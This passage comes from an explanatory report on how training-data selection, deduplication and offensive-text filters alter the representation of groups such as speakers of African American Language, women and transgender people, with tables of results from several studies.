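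Most methods score each item and then apply a rule, or *policy*, for choosing which items to keep based on their scores. Dharmasiri and colleagues compared five scores. Three measure difficulty, and computing them requires first training a preliminary model on the full dataset.

An example's EL2N score is based on the differences between the probability the model assigns to each class and the correct value, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The score is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If the model sees a waterbird on water and gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95, the differences are −0.05 and 0.05, and the score is about 0.07. If it sees a waterbird on land and gives "waterbird" only 0.2, the differences are −0.8 and 0.8, and the score is about 1.13.

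The uncertainty score is the entropy of the same probabilities. It is highest when the model gives every class the same probability, and it does not depend on the correct answer. If the background misleads the model into giving "waterbird" a probability of 0.02, EL2N rises to 1.39, but the uncertainty score is low because the model is confident. The forgetting score counts how often during training the model classifies an item correctly and later gets it wrong.

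The other two scores measure distance between embeddings, which usually come from a network trained on other data. SelfSup, which needs no labels, groups the embeddings into clusters and measures how far each item is from the nearest cluster's centre. SupProto measures how far each item is from the average embedding of its class.

Some methods choose the subset as a whole. *k-center greedy* repeatedly adds the item farthest from everything chosen so far, which spreads the subset evenly over the embedding space. Like semantic deduplication, it treats nearby items as redundant, so it tends to raise the share of unusual items and lower the share of common ones. Schuller and Ganacim warn against this when the subset has to represent a population. It can also reduce accuracy. With 0.5 percent of CelebA, average accuracy across the predicted facial attributes was 80.2 percent for k-center greedy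 and 82.6 percent for random selection.

Schuller and Ganacim's method divides the dataset into equal blocks, swaps items between blocks until the items in each block are well spread out, and picks one block at random. Every item still has the same chance of selection, so group shares stay the same on average. The method matched or slightly beat random selection in mean accuracy at every size they tested, but mean accuracy does not show how accurate the results were for any particular group.

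### Which examples each policy keeps

Dharmasiri and colleagues tested five policies: keep the highest-scoring examples ("hardest"), keep the lowest-scoring ("easiest"), keep those nearest the median score ("middle"), sample from each of 50 score bands, or choose at random. For comparison, they also drew group-balanced subsets, which required group labels that the five policies did not use.

On Waterbirds, the preliminary model tends to rely on the background and make large errors on waterbirds on land. Keeping the hardest images by EL2N score retains many of these birds, while keeping the easiest removes most of them. Keeping images with intermediate scores removes both the most typical images and those with the largest errors, so it can lose the hardest minority examples.

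This only works if the score picks out minority examples, which Dharmasiri and colleagues call *bias-conflicting* because they go against the usual pairing of class and spurious feature. They used average precision to measure how well each score ranked these examples first. A random order has an average precision of about the percentage of bias-conflicting examples in the data. EL2N and uncertainty clearly beat a random order on all five datasets in the main comparison. Forgetting was less consistent, with 23.9 against 4.7 for a random order on Waterbirds, but 35.9 against 30.4 on MetaShift, a set of cats and dogs photographed indoors or outdoors. SupProto was no better than a random order on CivilComments, at 37.3 against 38.2.

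Dharmasiri and colleagues conclude that embedding scores are less likely to accidentally make a dataset more biased. This is less certain for CelebA, where they found the two kinds of score gave signals of similar strength.

They measured the bias in each subset with this formula:

**bias level = the largest value of P(a | y) ÷ P(a), over all classes y and spurious features a**

Here P(a | y) is the share of class y that has feature a, and P(a) is the share of the whole dataset that has it. In Waterbirds, 95.0 percent of waterbird images show a water background, compared with 25.9 percent of all images, which gives a bias level of 3.67. If the background and the type of bird were independent, the level would be 1.

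The bias level also depends on class sizes. Dharmasiri and colleagues balanced the classes in every subset as far as they could, so about half the images in a small random subset of Waterbirds have water backgrounds. This balancing alone lowers the bias level to 1.87, even though about 95 percent of the waterbirds are still on water. The best comparison for a subset's bias level is therefore that of a random subset with similar class sizes.

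In such a comparison, the policy makes a large difference for difficulty scores. In a set of car pictures where an object in the scene is the spurious feature, a random tenth of the data had a bias level of 1.92. The hardest tenth by EL2N score had a bias level of 1.54, and the easiest tenth had 2.0. With SelfSup scores, the bias level was 1.92 or 1.93 under every policy.

### Less biased subsets and worse models

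Dharmasiri and colleagues tested on ten datasets whether lowering bias by keeping the hardest examples makes models fairer. With 40 percent of the data kept, the hardest examples by EL2N score gave better worst-group accuracy than random selection on six datasets and the same on one. The spurious features in those seven are colours, backgrounds or nearby objects. Random selection was better on MultiNLI, CelebA and CivilComments, and the last two are the only datasets of the ten whose groups involve people.

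The table compares worst-group accuracy, in percent, for those two and Waterbirds. All the policies except random use EL2N scores.

| Dataset | Share kept | Random | Hardest | Middle | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 40% | 58.2 | 74.6 | 50.5 | 30.2 |
| Waterbirds | 10% | 40.5 | 68.5 | 47.2 | 29.1 |
| Waterbirds | 5% | 44.7 | 31.9 | 42.7 | 24.8 |
| CelebA | 40% | 58.9 | 38.3 | 68.9 | 79.0 |
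| CelebA | 10% | 75.6 | 41.7 | 72.8 | 70.2 |
| CelebA | 5% | 47.2 | 40.0 | 41.1 | 80.6 |
| CivilComments | 40% | 77.4 | 63.0 | 63.9 | 43.2 |
| CivilComments | 10% | 77.9 | 5.0 | 80.6 | 34.8 |
| CivilComments | 5% | 66.6 | 7.2 | 58.0 | 29.6 |

The CelebA results for random selection rise and fall as the subset shrinks, so single comparisons in this table are somewhat unreliable. But keeping the hardest examples did worse than random selection on both CelebA and CivilComments at every size in the table, and also at 60 percent.

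Class balancing may explain the CelebA results. Blond people make up 15 percent of the photographs, so a class-balanced 40 percent subset includes all of them, whatever the policy. The score therefore affects only which non-blond people are kept. The hardest of these presumably have hair that looks almost blond, and a model trained on many of them may label fewer people blond, especially men. The easiest have obviously dark hair, and training on them would have the opposite effect. This fits the average accuracy, which was 94.9 percent with the hardest examples and 88.0 percent with the easiest.

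Very small subsets of the highest-scoring examples also include mislabelled and bizarre items alongside useful rare ones. On CivilComments, a model trained on the hardest 10 percent of examples classified only 10 percent of comments correctly overall, far worse than random guessing between two classes. Dharmasiri and colleagues tried discarding the examples with the top 3 percent of scores before selecting a subset. This made the subsets slightly more biased, but it made the models more accurate on the worst group in several cases where choosing the hardest examples had failed badly.

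They also separated difficulty from bias by holding the number of examples from each group fixed and changing how they chose them. On Waterbirds and the car pictures, choosing the hardest examples in each group gave similar or lower worst-group accuracy than choosing at random, although the bias levels were identical. Worst-group accuracy can therefore depend on which examples are kept from each group, as well as how many.

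Small random subsets balanced by group often did very well. A balanced 5 percent of Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.0 percent, compared with 44.7 percent for an ordinary random subset of the same size. Expanding the balanced subset to 60 percent of the data lowered worst-group accuracy to 77.6 percent, because the small groups had run out and the extra images came from the large ones.

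Dharmasiri and colleagues suggest that developers without group labels keep the hardest examples, provided the subset is large enough to match or beat the average performance of a random one. Their results for CelebA count against this advice. Keeping the hardest 40 percent of examples gave higher average accuracy than keeping a random 40 percent (94.9 versus 93.4 percent), but lower worst-group accuracy (38.3 versus 58.9 percent). The same happened at 60 percent on both CelebA and CivilComments.

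### Setting quotas by class

Score-based selection can also eliminate whole classes. In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) tested several such methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. One of them, Dynamic Uncertainty, favours images for which the model's confidence in the right answer varies most during training. It had some of the best average results with one network, but when it kept only 10 percent of the images, some classes had none left.

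Their alternative, DRoP (distributionally robust pruning), sets a quota for each class and fills it at random. Developers train a preliminary model on all the data, measure its error rate for each class on a validation set, and keep a fraction of each class in proportion to that error rate. Suppose two classes have 1,000 items each, with error rates of 10 and 30 percent. To keep 1,000 items in total, DRoP takes 250 from the first class and 750 from the second. To keep 1,600, it would need 1,200 from the second class, which has only 1,000, so it takes all of those and the other 600 from the first.

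Unequal quotas can make error rates more equal. In a simple model, Vysogorets and colleagues considered two classes of equal size, one twice as spread out as the other. The boundary with the lowest average error misclassified 4.8 percent of the compact class and 12.1 percent of the spread-out one. Keeping twice as many items from the spread-out class moved the boundary so that both error rates were 9.1 percent, only slightly above the original average of about 8.5 percent. Removing the items closest to each class's centre also cut the compact class more heavily, but the boundary hardly moved because the remaining items no longer had the shape of the original classes. Choosing items at random within each class avoids this distortion.

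On CIFAR-100, removing half the images with DRoP raised one network's accuracy on its worst class from 35.8 to 45.4 percent but lowered its average accuracy by just under 6 points. On Waterbirds, DRoP shifted the data towards the minority groups and improved worst-group accuracy, but average accuracy dropped sharply once 40 percent or less of the data remained.

Vysogorets and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied classes. Most are kinds of animal, plant or object, although five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 are people: babies, boys, girls, men and women. The groups in Waterbirds are only stand-ins for demographic groups. A quota for a class does not protect a minority within it. Men make up about 6 percent of the blond people in CelebA, and random selection within the blond class would keep that share about the same on average, however large the quota. Separate quotas for blond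 men and blond women would solve this, but developers would then need gender labels for both the training and validation sets.

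## Deduplication

Deduplication programs compare items with one another, so the share of a group's items they keep depends on how many copies of those items the pool contains and on what they treat as a copy.

### How programs recognise duplicates

*Exact deduplication* removes only identical items, so two copies of a page that differ only in their dates both survive. A variant finds identical passages inside different pages. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, deleted repeats of any passage of at least 50 tokens. In C4, a popular collection of web text, one 61-word sentence about wedding design appeared 61,036 times.

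*Near-duplicate deduplication* usually compares the runs of consecutive words in two texts. Their *Jaccard similarity* is the number of distinct runs that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in at least one. For example, a text of 104 words contains 100 runs of five words. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the old and new versions share 95 of 105 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.90. In a text of only 24 words, the same change leaves 15 shared runs out of 25, a similarity of 0.60.

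Comparing every pair of pages this way would take too long, so many pipelines use a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function turns each run into a number, and the program records the smallest number for each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, a dataset in more than 1,000 languages, used 112 such numbers per text. They divided these into 14 sets of eight and matched two texts if all eight numbers agreed in at least one set. For texts with similarity s:

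**chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14**

The two versions of the longer text would almost certainly match, but the two versions of the shorter one would match only about 21 percent of the time. A group that writes mostly short posts could therefore keep more of its near-copies than a group that writes long articles. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports the opposite problem with another method, SimHash, which wrongly matched long documents. The corpus's developers therefore stopped relying on it for texts of more than 6,000 characters.

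Spelling and script also affect which copies deduplication finds. *Data Caricatures* notes that copies of the same hip hop lyrics can differ in spelling, such as "going" and "goin". Each respelling alters up to five runs, so deduplication is more likely to miss copies of text in a variety without a fixed spelling. Thai and Chinese do not put spaces between words, so a program that relies on spaces would not find the right runs to compare. Penedo and colleagues therefore chose a word-splitting tool for each language, using a related language's tool where none existed.

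*Semantic deduplication* compares embeddings, so it can match items that share no words or pixels, such as two photographs of the same building from different angles. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Developers choose a threshold and treat pairs above it as duplicates. Li and colleagues warn that a fixed threshold such as 0.95 removes too many documents near the boundary. They replaced it with a weighted vote for pairs scoring between 0.90 and 1, mainly to avoid losing technical pages.

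### How copy rates change group shares

Suppose a pool has 900 items from a majority group and 100 from a minority group. If the majority's items are 300 distinct items that each appear three times, and the minority's are all unique, deduplication leaves 300 majority items and 100 minority items. The minority's share rises from 10 to 25 percent. If instead the majority's items are all unique and the minority's are 20 distinct items that each appear five times, deduplication leaves 900 majority items and 20 minority items, and the minority's share falls to about 2 percent.

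When deduplication keeps one copy of each original, a group's retention rate is one divided by its average number of copies per original. The ratio of the minority's retention rate to the majority's is therefore the majority's average number of copies divided by the minority's. This ratio is 3 in the first example and 1/5 in the second.

Whether 10 or 25 percent is the better figure depends on what the dataset should represent. If the majority's items are agency reports that each ran in three newspapers, 25 percent is closer to the minority's share of the writing, and 10 percent is closer to its share of what readers saw.

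Duplication rates also vary by source. Lee and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 13.6 percent of a collection of news articles, 3.0 percent of C4 and 0.4 percent of English Wikipedia. A group that appears mostly in the news would therefore lose a larger share of its mentions than one that appears mostly in Wikipedia. Much of the duplicated text in C4 and Wikipedia was computer-generated, with only names, places or dates changed, so deleting it may remove little human-written text.

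Developers can partly reverse the effect by repeating some of the surviving pages. Penedo and colleagues recorded how many copies each page originally had. In most of the languages they checked, pages with only one copy or a great many copies failed their later quality filters more often than pages with a moderate number. They therefore used pages of those two kinds only once and repeated some of the others up to 10 times. This improved their models, but it favours groups whose work is moderately copied. In the first example above, repeating the majority's 300 originals five times each would give 1,500 items against the minority's 100, so the minority's share would be about 6 percent, lower than before deduplication.

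Stricter deduplication does not always produce better models. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applied MinHash to a set of educational web pages, which left 16 percent of the tokens, and then compared three ways to remove repeated passages from the remaining text. The strictest left 12.7 percent of the original tokens and gave worse benchmark results than the other two, which left more than 14 percent. Developers who found that strict deduplication hurt one group could therefore try a looser rule without necessarily making the model worse.

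### Languages and dialects

The clearest evidence for text comes from comparing languages. Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026), in *From Zero to Hero*, collected 15 years of Armenian news and removed exact and near duplicates, which made up 22.4 percent of the documents. The same procedure removed only 0.9 percent of a companion Russian collection. If a developer had combined equal numbers of documents from the two collections before deduplication, the Armenian share would have fallen from 50 to about 44 percent. The team set the similarity threshold below the standard 0.8 because newspapers often edit the agency stories they reprint, and the team says 0.8 misses most of these edited reprints.

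The Armenian model's prediction error kept falling as the researchers trained it on the deduplicated text up to eight times, so the smaller dataset still provided useful training material.

Škorić and Palma (2026), in *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora*, found a larger difference between Wikipedias in South Slavic languages. They filtered out articles so similar that a program had probably generated them from a template, keeping 42 percent of the Serbian articles and 95 percent of the Bulgarian ones. The Serbian collection started with more than twice as many articles as the Bulgarian one and ended with slightly fewer.

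The losses were so heavy partly because Škorić and Palma deleted every article above their similarity cutoff, instead of keeping one from each set. In the example with 300 originals in three copies each, deleting every item that has a copy would remove the whole majority group. But Serbian writers probably lost much less than the article count suggests. After filtering, the frequencies of common words in the Serbian Wikipedia were much closer to those in a general collection of Serbian text, as expected if most of the deleted articles were templates.

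Semantic deduplication across languages could have a larger effect, because it might treat translations as copies. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured how 1,000 English texts and their translations into Chinese, French and German would each change a model's parameters during training. In weaker models, the effects of a text and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts. In stronger models, the effects were more alike, so translations behaved increasingly like duplicates.

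This gives developers a reason to remove translations, which could leave some languages with very little text. In *FineWeb2*, about 70 percent of language-script pairs get more than half their documents from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A program that matched texts by meaning across languages might discard many of these Bible passages as copies of the English ones. *FineWeb2* avoided this by using MinHash on each language separately.

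There is very little evidence about how deduplication affects dialects, or other groups of authors within one language. *Data Caricatures* did not test any deduplication method on AAL, but it reports that about 12 percent of the C4 documents that a classifier labelled as AAL share runs of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Many websites publish the same lyrics, so deduplication might remove a larger share of AAL than of other English. It might also make the remaining AAL more like everyday speech, since fewer of the documents would be songs. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility.

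### SemDeDup and FairDeDup

More direct evidence about demographic groups comes from images. SemDeDup, which Abbas and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a widely used method of semantic deduplication. It turns every image into an embedding with an existing model such as CLIP. Comparing all pairs among 400 million images would take more than 10^17 calculations, so SemDeDup divides the embeddings into clusters and compares only images in the same cluster. It treats images whose similarity exceeds a threshold as duplicates, keeps the one farthest from the cluster's centre and drops the others.

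Suppose a pool contains 900 images of a majority group and 100 of a minority group, all showing different people and scenes. An embedding model trained on few pictures of the minority group may miss differences between that group's images and place them too close together. If deduplication then groups the 100 minority images into 50 sets of supposed duplicates, keeps one image from each set, and removes no majority images, the minority's share falls from 10 to about 5 percent.

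Programs that match records of people can make a similar mistake. Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues (2023) tested 13 matching methods in *Through the Fairness Lens* and found that they could be unfair when names were more alike in one group than in another. A hospital using such a program to find patients registered twice might merge the records of two different people.

A group's size has the opposite effect. Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million web pages and found that, in larger samples, the average page was more similar to its nearest neighbour. If two groups' images are equally varied, the larger group should have more close neighbours and lose a larger share of its images to deduplication at any given similarity threshold.

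The rule for choosing which duplicate to keep can also change the data's demographic make-up, because semantic duplicates may show different people. *Olmo 3* kept the most recent version of near-duplicate web pages. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) applied a method based on SemDeDup to videos, removing about 30 percent of them and keeping the highest-resolution version. If a video from a richer place matched one from a poorer place, this rule would favour the one filmed with the better camera.

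In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) changed this rule to keep more images of under-represented groups. They wrote captions for 110 descriptions of people, such as "old Latino woman", and used CLIP to turn each description into an embedding. Within each cluster, their program tracks the average similarity between the images it has kept and each description. For each new set of duplicates, it finds the description with the lowest average and keeps the image closest to it. For example, if few of the images kept so far from a cluster of medical photographs resemble "old Latino woman", the program keeps the duplicate that best fits that description.

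The program does this separately for each cluster. Otherwise it could make up for keeping too few women among the doctors by keeping extra women among the nurses. But if the clustering puts male dancers in one cluster and female dancers in another, the program can do little to balance them.

### Effects on models and on group shares

Slyman and colleagues trained CLIP models on three versions of LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images: all 375 million that were still available, the half that SemDeDup kept, and the half that FairDeDup kept. On six standard measures of image recognition and search, neither half-size dataset lowered the score by more than 0.8 percentage points.

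They then tested the models on FACET, a set of photographs in which reviewers labelled people's occupations or activities and their apparent gender, skin tone and age. For up to 52 categories, such as nurse or dancer, they compared how often the model correctly classified people in two groups. The table gives the average and largest gaps across categories, in percentage points.

| Groups compared | Gap | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
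|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine | Average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Masculine and feminine | Largest | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin | Average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Lighter and darker skin | Largest | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger | Average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and younger | Largest | 26.8 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| Middle-aged and older | Average | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
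| Middle-aged and older | Largest | 25.2 | 24.8 | 15.3 |

SemDeDup widened both gender gaps, had mixed results for skin tone and slightly narrowed the age gaps. FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup on every measure except the average gap between middle-aged and younger people.

A second test used FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by race, gender and age. The researchers searched it with 240 descriptions, such as "a photo of a smart person", and compared each group's share of the top 1,000 results with its share of the collection. The favoured gender was typically over-represented by about 13 percent with the model trained on all the data, 17 percent with SemDeDup and about 13 percent with FairDeDup. For race, SemDeDup reduced the over-representation of the most favoured group but worsened the under-representation of the least favoured one, while FairDeDup reduced both. For age, SemDeDup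 had the same mixed effect, and FairDeDup made both measures worse than training on all the data did.

These results do not show that removing duplicates caused the changes. Slyman and colleagues did not train a model on a random half of the data, and such a model might also have had larger gender gaps. Every model went through its dataset 16 times, so those trained on half the data also had half as much training. Differences between training runs may explain some of the results too. For instance, accuracy at recognising handwritten digits rose from 39 percent with all the data to 55 percent with SemDeDup, although overall benchmark performance hardly changed.

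LAION-400M has no demographic labels, so the researchers deduplicated the FACET photographs themselves to measure changes in composition. They repeated this 10 times with different random clusterings. The share of people outside the largest gender category fell from 32.92 percent to 31.91 percent with SemDeDup and 32.29 percent with FairDeDup. The share outside the largest skin-tone category fell from 51.28 percent to 50.46 percent with SemDeDup and 51.06 percent with FairDeDup, and the share outside the largest age category fell from 44.74 percent to 43.62 and 44.06 percent, respectively. FairDeDup prevented about two-fifths of the loss seen with SemDeDup for gender and age, and about three-quarters for skin tone.

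The shifts are small. For gender, SemDeDup kept images of people outside the largest category at about 0.95 times the rate for people inside it. But the smaller gender groups lost a larger share of their images, which is the opposite of what one would expect from group size alone. Either those images really were more alike, or CLIP placed them too close together, and the experiment does not show which. The shifts might be larger or smaller in LAION-400M, where copies may be more or less common.

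FairDeDup is still subject to the bias of its embedding model, CLIP, because it uses CLIP both to find duplicate images and to classify the people in them. If CLIP places images of two different women too close together, FairDeDup still discards one of the images. If CLIP is poor at recognising older Latino women, the image FairDeDup keeps to represent them may show somebody else. A group's description may also have a low average similarity only because CLIP gives its wording low scores, and FairDeDup will then favour a group that the cluster already represents well.

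## Filters for offensive and sexual text

*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) describes three common ways to remove offensive and sexual text. A list of blocked web addresses removes whole sites, which works for pornography but leaves abuse on ordinary websites. A *blocklist* of words removes any document that contains one of them. A *toxicity classifier* learns from examples that people have labelled and scores how likely each text is to be abusive. DeepMind filtered the data for its Gopher model with Google's SafeSearch, which mostly catches pornography. The Allen Institute used fastText classifiers to remove hateful and sexual text from its Dolma dataset.

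### How a harmless sentence can fail both filters

In African American Language (AAL), "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". C4's blocklist, which was originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, includes "ass". The filter deletes any page that contains a listed word, regardless of the page's length or the word's meaning. It would delete a long blog post about a school reunion for containing the first sentence, but would keep the post if the blogger had written the second instead.

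A toxicity classifier gives a score instead. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested both sentences on Perspective, a widely used classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw. The AAL sentence scored 0.95 and the other 0.06. The score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. A developer who removed everything above 0.8 would lose only the AAL sentence, while a threshold of 0.05 would remove both. The blog post might survive the 0.8 threshold, because the classifier would score it as a whole and the other paragraphs could lower the score.

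Perspective was trained on labels from crowd workers who saw only the text of each comment, not who wrote it. Sap and colleagues studied how such labels affect a classifier, using about 25,000 labelled tweets whose dialect they estimated. The more a tweet resembled AAL, the more likely workers were to have called it offensive (a correlation of 0.42). The researchers then trained a classifier on the labels. Among tweets that workers had not considered offensive, it wrongly marked 46.3 percent of those in AAL as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in White-aligned English, the variety typical of white Americans.

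The classifier's overall accuracy was higher for AAL, at 94.3 percent against 87.5 percent. The workers had labelled most of the AAL tweets in this collection offensive, so a classifier that over-used the label still usually agreed with them. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for AAL.

The collection of those tweets started from a search for hate-speech terms, so they were not typical. But in a separate set of ordinary tweets, from people who had stated their race in a survey, the classifier was also about 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five collections of tweets.

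These comparisons assume that the average tweet is no more offensive in one dialect than in another, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. Their second experiment does not need that assumption, because the tweets stayed the same and only the instructions changed. Workers given no information about dialect said that 42.5 percent of AAL tweets could offend someone. Telling workers the likely dialect lowered the figure to 33.1 percent, and asking them to consider the author's likely race lowered it to 30.1 percent. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, but the result still suggests that developers could reduce the bias by changing how they collect labels.

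*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that words for identities, such as "gay", are unusually common in text that people have labelled toxic. A classifier trained on such text can therefore learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse and give a high toxicity score to an announcement of a gay couple's wedding.

### What C4's blocklist removed

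Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, made the first large measurement of whose text a blocklist removes. They compared C4 with a version that had gone through every filter except the blocklist, and used a dialect classifier built for tweets to label each document with its most likely variety of English. The blocklist removed 42 percent of the documents labelled AAL and 32 percent of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent of those labelled White-aligned English and 7.2 percent of the rest.

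The blocklist reduced the ratio of AAL to White-aligned documents by 38 percent. In a later count with the same classifier, *Data Caricatures* found about 447,000 AAL documents before the blocklist and 281,000 after it, a loss of 37 percent. But AAL made up only 0.11 percent of the documents before the blocklist, so most of its scarcity in C4 has other causes. Native speakers found no features of AAL in many of the documents the classifier labelled as AAL.

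The blocklist also changed what kind of AAL remained. *Data Caricatures* used another program to detect 17 grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home". All of them became rarer after the blocklist, some more than others. Omission of "is" or "are" was the most common feature before the blocklist and far less prominent after it. AAL speakers differ by region and class in how often they use such features, so the blocklist may have removed more text from some speakers than from others.

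A blocklist is more likely to remove long documents because one match anywhere is enough. If one word in 10,000 is on the list and the matches are spread at random, a 400-word page has about a 4 percent chance of containing a match, and a 1,400-word page has a 13 percent chance. Dodge and colleagues report totals that fit this pattern. The blocklist removed about 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the tokens, so the deleted documents averaged roughly 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430. A group that writes long articles can lose more text than its share of deleted pages suggests.

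Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Some of the remaining 69 percent may still have been harmful, since a cluster about politics can include racist rants.

They also searched for 22 kinds of identity mention and measured how strongly each was associated with removal. The measure, *pointwise mutual information*, compares the removal rate for documents with a given mention to the overall rate:

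**association = log (removal rate with the mention ÷ overall removal rate)**

The measure is zero if mentioning a group makes no difference to whether a document is deleted. Words for sexual orientations, including "heterosexual", had higher values than those for racial and ethnic groups. The researchers read a sample of 50 deleted documents and judged 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these were about same-sex marriage. The blocklist therefore deleted a good deal of harmless text about gay people, but most of the documents in this small sample were the offensive or sexual text it was meant to remove. Dodge and colleagues nevertheless recommend that developers stop using blocklists on web text, because whether a word is offensive depends on the context and the speaker.

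### Effects on mentions of men and women

Many developers have moved to other filters since C4, and outsiders often can't check how these work. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025 preprint, later published at AAAI) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones usually describe their filtering only in general terms. They then tested seven filters that they could find or rebuild in working form.

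The study searched five samples of about 100,000 English web pages each for names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Wikidata provided each person's gender and origin, so there was no need to guess them from the text. The figures in the table are the percentages of mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from former colonies and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

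| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| HateBase list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective, above 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
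| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise that the first five filters, which target harmful text, removed women at higher rates than men. The gap is clear for three of them, but Perspective removed women and men at almost the same rate. C4's blocklist also removed a larger share of Western people than of post-colonial people, so it did not consistently favour the groups that are already better represented.

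These filters had little effect on composition because they removed so little. Women's share of all mentions fell from 21.5 percent before filtering to about 21.2 percent after C4's blocklist. The last two filters, which select for quality, had a much larger effect in the other direction, and the one based on Reddit raised women's share to nearly 25 percent. But neither can replace a harm filter, since both kept a higher percentage of the sentences flagged by the other filters than of sentences in general.

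Part of the gender gap comes from the subject matter. Among Western women mentioned in the text that the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common occupations of Western women in the full samples. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that such removals are not necessarily bad. However, some matches had nothing to do with abuse, since the phrases that most often triggered the HateBase list included "slave" and "married to". The list could therefore remove a history of the slave trade or a sentence about someone's marriage.

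The classifiers also disagreed about what was harmful. The profanity-check classifier flagged only 36 percent of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Bias found in one toxicity classifier is therefore a poor guide to what another will remove. The study covers only people notable enough to appear in Wikidata, most of them Western men, and it counts whom a text mentions rather than who wrote it.

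### Transgender people and the 2026 audit

The June 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues covered more than named people. It tested four filters: C4's blocklist for sexual words, a list of slurs from HateBase, Dolma's classifier, and HateBERT, a classifier based on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. It also tested three *guardrails*, models that check prompts and answers while a chatbot is in use. Guardrails do not change the training data, but they can block mentions of a group a second time. The table shows the percentage of sentences that each system flagged.

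| System | Transgender | Cisgender | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 76.8 | 48.5 | 61.4 | 47.3 |
| HateBase list | 3.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma's classifier | 20.5 | 23.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 38.1 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 19.4 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 48.1 | 33.0 | 43.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 68.3 | 43.6 | 56.5 | 42.1 |

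Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups. C4's blocklist and the guardrails do over-flag transgender people, but the other three filters do not. The guardrails come from organisations on different continents, so one company's definition of harm probably doesn't explain why they all over-flag these groups.

Because these rates cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, they don't show how much ordinary text about transgender people a filter would remove. Suppose the four filters together flag 100 of 10,000 sentences about transgender people and 200 of 10,000 about cisgender people. At the rates in the table, C4's blocklist would remove 77 sentences about transgender people and 97 about cisgender people, even though the table gives a higher percentage for transgender people.

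The published figures also don't quite fit this description of the sample. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100 percent. For cisgender mentions they add up to 77 percent, so some of those sentences seem to have no flag. Leaving out the unflagged sentences would raise the blocklist's rate for cisgender mentions to at least 63 percent and might narrow the gap.

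The regional results are even more uneven. C4's blocklist flagged 99.3 percent of the sentences mentioning Central America, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1 percent. C4's rate is so close to 100 percent that many of the sentences may have come from a few similar sources, such as pornographic advertisements, rather than from typical writing about the region.

The two students judged 500 of the sentences, a sample weighted towards those on which the automated systems disagreed. They agreed on 85 percent of their decisions, and their *Cohen's kappa* was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their reasons show why the task is difficult. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the text presented sex workers as goods for sale, but wanted to keep 22 others, including an advertisement for call girls, partly so that sex workers would not disappear from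 the data.

Filters also miss harmful text. Among about 257,000 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, MD-Judge marked 2,948 as toxic or as harmful representations of people. A filter can therefore remove harmless mentions of a group while leaving abuse of the same group in the data.

### What filtering achieves

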